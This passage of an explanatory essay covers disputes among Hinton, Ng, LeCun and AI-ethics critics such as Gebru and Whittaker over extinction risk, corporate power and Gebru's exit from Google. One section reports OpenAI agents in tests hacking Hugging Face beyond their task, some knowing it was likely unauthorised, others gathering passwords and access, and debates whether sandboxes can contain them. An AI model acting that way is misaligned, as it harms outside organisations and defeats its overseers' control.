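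In June 2023, a week after Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, Ng published a letter in his newsletter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He accepted that AI posed other risks, including bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and the concentration of power, but he did not understand how it could lead to human extinction. He noted that people had panicked about earlier technologies too, once fearing that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

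False alarms about elevators are a reason to be wary of alarms in general, but they don't show whether this one is false. Ng seems to have thought so too, because he observed that the current wave of fear had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He wrote that he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and promised to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. Bengio had described several ways AI could cause disaster in his essay on rogue AI a few weeks earlier.

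Ng talked to Hinton, among others, and they published a recording of their conversation. Both wanted AI researchers to reach a common view of the main risks, as climate scientists had done on global warming. Hinton's reason was that as long as researchers disagree, other people can "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*.

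They also agreed that language models understand the world, at least to some extent. Hinton argued that a model turns words into features and predicts the next word from complicated interactions between them, rather than simply counting which words occur together. He thinks our brains do something similar when we understand a sentence. Ng had been impressed by an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody told the model the rules or even that there was a board, but the researchers found a representation of the current position in the activity of its units. But Ng added that the question is partly philosophical, because there is no accepted test for understanding.

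Hinton hoped that settling whether chatbots understand what they write would bring researchers closer on the risks. Ng accepted that the models understand but still did not expect them to threaten humanity. LeCun reached much the same conclusion, though he believed their understanding was very superficial. Their disagreement with Hinton about the risks was evidently more about whether a capable system would seek control, and whether people could stop it, than about whether chatbots understand.

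### The exchange of October 2023

In the autumn, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want open-source rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he called requiring a licence to develop AI a "colossally dumb idea", but said he supported thoughtful regulation.

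Such a rule could favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and safety tests. Someone who openly releases a model for anyone to download, run and change has no income from it to cover those costs, and cannot vouch for what strangers will do with it. But the effect depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Elon Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", and a licence could in principle apply only to such clusters.

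On 31 October Ng wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear for the future of AI was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists push through rules that suppressed open source. Hinton replied on X the same day. He wrote that Ng was claiming the idea of AI making us extinct was "a big-tech conspiracy", and that one data point did not fit this claim: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

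Hinton's answer refutes the idea that everyone who warns of extinction is serving a company. If anything, he was arguing against his own financial interest. He had given up a senior job at Google, and the AI company he had invested in, Aidan Gomez's Cohere, did not share his alarm. Gomez told the Associated Press in May that talk of AI models getting hold of nuclear weapons was "not a productive discourse" and was hurting practical work on policy (O'Brien).

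But in the remarks SiliconANGLE quotes, Ng had accused large companies, not independent scientists. A company can use a sincere warning to get the rules it wants, and Hinton's resignation has no bearing on whether any company was doing so. Nor would the warning be false just because a company profited from it.

LeCun took a position between them. He joked that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning his employer Meta, was releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk". He then backed away from the charge of lying, VentureBeat reported. He wrote that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, but that they were wrong and exaggerated. He blamed a superiority complex, which he said led them to believe that it was fine for them to build powerful AI but not for the general public, and that superhuman AI was imminent and would resemble current language models.

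Meta also had an interest in this dispute, since its strategy relied on open release. LeCun admitted to TIME that working there influenced his opinion "to some extent". He defended open release on the grounds that such models had been available for several years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered pathogens that people had predicted. That was fair evidence about the models of 2023, but open release is hard to reconcile with his faith in the off switch, because a developer cannot switch off copies of a published model that other people run.

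Ng and LeCun remained friends with Hinton despite their disagreements. Ng posted a photograph of himself at the party for Hinton's retirement from Google, and LeCun posted one with Hinton and Bengio, as a reminder that people can disagree about important things and remain good friends.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

LeCun had not changed his mind by 1 October 2026, when Fortune published *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline were actually about recent incidents with rogue agents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

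Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also blames the company. She thinks basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack, and that talk of machines with intentions lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful (AI Now Institute). LeCun, however, told Fortune that company heads who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, it is harder to believe that companies spread fear for commercial gain, though they might still hope it leads to favourable rules.

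Hinton found the incidents "somewhat scary". He told reporters in August that as the systems get smarter, they will have more complex intentions and "more and more ability to escape control" (Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*). He doesn't believe people will be able to contain them by outthinking them. He also pointed out that a defender has to stop every attack, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

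OpenAI's account partly supports both sides. The company had run the tests with reduced safeguards and has since built more isolated sandboxes, much as LeCun would advise. But it disputes that the agents did what it had asked. It had told them to break into test software, not into another company, and it describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but did it anyway. Others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Hinton had predicted about subgoals, and the agents did not need a desire to dominate anyone to behave this way.

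LeCun can accept all of that and still hold that a better sandbox would have stopped them. His main disagreement with Hinton is over whether containment can keep up as the systems improve. LeCun's view implies that escapes should become rarer as companies learn basic security, whereas Hinton expects more of them. In August Meta disclosed that one of its agents had hacked another organisation, and in late September OpenAI reported further hacks, some of which had happened after it added extra safeguards. The evidence from those few months favours Hinton, but the period is short and the companies had only just begun to repair their defences.

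## Why did AI-ethics researchers object, and what did Hinton reply?

LeCun and Ng thought Hinton was wrong about where AI was heading. Researchers in AI ethics objected to his priorities and to his public silence while Google got rid of people who criticised its technology. The complaint about his silence goes back to December 2020, when Hinton was a vice president at Google and Timnit Gebru left the company after a dispute over a research paper.

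### How Gebru left Google

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She had made her name with a facial recognition study she wrote with Joy Buolamwini. The software they tested misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they wrote a paper with Mitchell and several others.

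In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used existing research rather than new experiments to ask whether language models were getting too big. Training one version of Google's model BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States, and they pointed out that the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit from such models.

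They also worried about the training text. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, which excluded pornography but also material by and for LGBTQ people. Nobody could check datasets of this size properly, so the paper recommended collecting only as much text as developers could document.

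The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. Bender and Gebru held that a language model learns only from the form of language, without access to what the words mean. They described it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, like a parrot that repeats phrases without knowing what they imply. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may then trust text that nobody is accountable for. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper does not discuss the danger of a takeover by machines.

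In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru had about a week to comply. Her manager had a document listing the objections, but Kacholia had told him to read it to her and not hand it over. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how she might revise the paper, and Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had followed the order.

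Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. She also wrote to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions, cited that message as unfit for a manager, and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects".

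Gebru announced that Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company respected "her decision to resign", in an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that reviewers had one day to read the paper she co-wrote, instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. In her own email, Gebru said she had told the press and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and in two months had received only requests for updates from them.

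Gebru offered to leave, but on terms and at a date that Google refused. Google then ended her employment immediately, partly over a different email, which is closer to a dismissal than to accepting a resignation. Dean's criticism of the paper does little to explain this. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on shrinking models and measuring their bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference accepted the paper.

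By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing Gebru's dismissal, MIT Technology Review reported. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had taken confidential documents. According to Simonite's sources, she had been searching her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. Dean later said he was sorry that Google had not handled Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity".

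### The question on CNN

On 2 May 2023, the day after the news of Hinton's resignation, Jake Tapper told him on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) that whistleblowers had been warning about AI for years and that Google had forced out one of them, Gebru. Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind them more.

Hinton first corrected Tapper, who had taken Gebru for a man. He then said that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine", that it was easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first", and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He did not say whether he wished he had supported them. About a minute later, he said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" himself.

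Later articles shortened this answer. Fast Company and Rolling Stone wrote that Hinton had called Gebru's ideas less existentially serious, but he had said "their concerns", meaning those of the whistleblowers in general. The difference is small, because Gebru was the only one Tapper had named. Rolling Stone also left out Hinton's remark about leaving first, which came closest to explaining his silence. Fast Company quoted it later in its interview with one of his critics.

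### What the critics said

Meredith Whittaker gave the fullest reply that week, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app Signal. While at Google she had organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build image-recognition software for American military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019, and Google says she chose to leave. She made several separate claims:

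- Hinton showed no solidarity. She called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not supported Gebru, Mitchell and others when they took risks much earlier in their careers.
- Present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, who are mostly people with little power.
- Fear of superintelligence distracts the public from the handful of corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves.
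- There is no evidence that these models have a "spark of consciousness", and people can still unplug the servers.
- Leaving may be easier, but organising inside a company works better, because employees can refuse together to do the work.

She also noted that the earliest and most specific warnings had generally come from women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, but the public took notice only once it heard them "from the father".

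Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about "something farther off" (O'Brien).

In August, Gebru told Rolling Stone that Hinton had been nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. Rumman Chowdhury, who had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and later led an ethics team at Twitter, said that people whose main fear is extinction tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality. In her view, that is why they think the biggest problem in the world is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. She also called it "insane" to think that only the people building a technology that could kill everyone are skilled enough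 to deal with it.

Chowdhury's explanation may be right about who worries, but it can't show whether their worry is mistaken. The same goes for Whittaker's suggestion that Hinton fears superintelligence because men like him would no longer be the most powerful beings in the world.

### Does Hinton have an answer on his silence?

Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment, but he told Rolling Stone that he had not interacted with Gebru at Google. He said he had decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views of it. He also stood by his view that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", although he said these are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently" (Rolling Stone India).

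Even if an AI takeover is the worse danger, that does not justify a senior scientist's silence when his employer suppresses a paper about a lesser one. The disagreement among Hinton's colleagues is a better reason for his silence, because an outsider to the dispute could hardly tell who had behaved well. But Dean had openly confirmed that he and Kacholia had decided against publication. Hinton could have objected to that decision without agreeing with Gebru's paper or taking a side on whether she had resigned.

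Hinton's warning about AI can be true even if he failed his colleagues in 2020. But the criticism matters for his remedy, because he was relying on the companies' own researchers to keep AI under control, and they can do that only if they are able to report bad news. A company that can block a paper about bias can also block one about loss of control. Whittaker argued that staying silent while a company retaliates against critics means "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns".

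There is some evidence that the problem went beyond Gebru. Simonite describes how, after Gebru left, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported. In December 2020, Gebru had asked for whistleblower protection and outside oversight of technology companies. Hinton's 2026 call for independent evaluators is a step in the same direction, although outside evaluators still depend on insiders to know where to look.

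Whether leaving is better than organising probably depends on who is leaving. Hinton's resignation made the front page of the *New York Times*, and few employees could expect the same coverage. Organising had mixed results at Google. The company created a new internal review panel after the Maven protests, but thousands of signatures did not get Gebru her job back. Bengio took the opposite view from Whittaker in 2026, when he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

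### Two meanings of "existential"

Hinton used "existential" for a threat to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker used it for a threat to the life or livelihood of particular people. In 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial-recognition match and held her for 11 hours on suspicion of robbery and carjacking. Workers in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, reported severe trauma from watching videos of murder and child abuse to help train ChatGPT to recognize explicit content. Harms like these can wreck a person's life but do not threaten humanity's survival, so Hinton and Whittaker can both be right under their own definitions.

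The remaining disagreement is about likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent has a strong reason to rank it first, while Whittaker considered it "largely kind of made up", and on that view any attention it gets is wasted. Her reasons were not very good. She argued that the models are not conscious, but Hinton's argument never assumed that they were. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued similarly, calling much of the talk of extinction "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" and saying that current systems were like applied statistics, with no capacity for deeper understanding, empathy or sentience (AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023)).

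Whittaker's point about the servers is stronger, because AI depends on buildings, electricity and cooling water that people control. But, as with LeCun's off switch, somebody has to notice in time that a system needs unplugging.

### Hinton on parrots and consciousness

Hinton has since attacked the claim in the title of Gebru's paper. On the Big Technology podcast, around the beginning of June 2026, he called the idea that chatbots do not understand "complete nonsense" because "you can't answer a question unless you understand the question". CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes this remark and presents it as a reply to the "stochastic parrot" argument.

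That refutation is too hasty. Bender and Gebru knew that models gave correct answers. They cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and found that the models had been relying on them. This was fair evidence about the models of 2020. It is much harder to explain away the success of agents that discover unknown software flaws, and "haphazardly stitching together" is no longer a good description of such systems. Most of the paper does not depend on that description, though. A model that understands every word can still reproduce the prejudices in its training text, use a great deal of energy and produce statements for which nobody is accountable.

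In the same interview Hinton said he believed that AI systems were "already conscious". Part of his evidence was that researchers describe chatbots as "aware" of being tested, and "aware" implies consciousness in everyday speech. Critics reply that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything (Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*), and they seem right that a choice of words proves little. Nick Frosst, a former protégé of Hinton's who co-founded Cohere, had debated him in Toronto in 2025 and rated language models "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree" (University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*).

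So Hinton now holds the belief that Whittaker thought was behind the fear of AI in 2023. But he says he rarely mentions it because it "puts people off from the other safety messages".

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Others shared Whittaker and Mitchell's view that Hinton's warning drew attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in reply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Hinton's answer to Rolling Stone implies the same. In practice, though, attention to one might still crowd out the other.

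Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

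The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points. It should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

Only the second experiment gave any real hint of distraction. The rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

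This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read a few headlines once, whereas Hinton's warnings have been in the news for years. They could also raise one rating without lowering another, while parliamentary committees have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, reaches much the same conclusion, that the result counts against distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Whittaker mainly feared that people would overlook corporate control, and whether they do depends at least as much on institutions as on what the public worries about.

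Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, people who share Hinton's fear have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

### Corporate power in 2026

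Gebru still held this view in the autumn of 2026, when she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel". She said that claims of existential risk were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules meant to restrain them. In her view, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws (Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026)). In November she again raised the environmental damage that her 2021 paper had warned of, and argued that AI data centres were not really necessary (Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*).

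Hinton has moved closer to the ethics researchers on corporate power. He said on the Big Technology podcast that large public companies have a duty to maximise profits for shareholders, not to avoid harming humanity, and that "the invisible hand of economic competition" should not design intelligent beings. Whittaker had similarly argued in 2023 that the corporations' interests give a good idea of how they will use AI.

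Gebru and Hinton still disagree about what AI companies are selling. She sees unreliable, oversold software, while he sees systems that may become too capable to control. The attack on Hugging Face fits both descriptions in part, because OpenAI's safeguards were poor and its agents were very good at getting around them. Making companies legally liable for such damage would serve Gebru's purpose and give companies a reason to do the safety work Hinton wants. It would do much less to prevent the outcome he fears most, a permanent loss of human control, because no court could then enforce a judgment.
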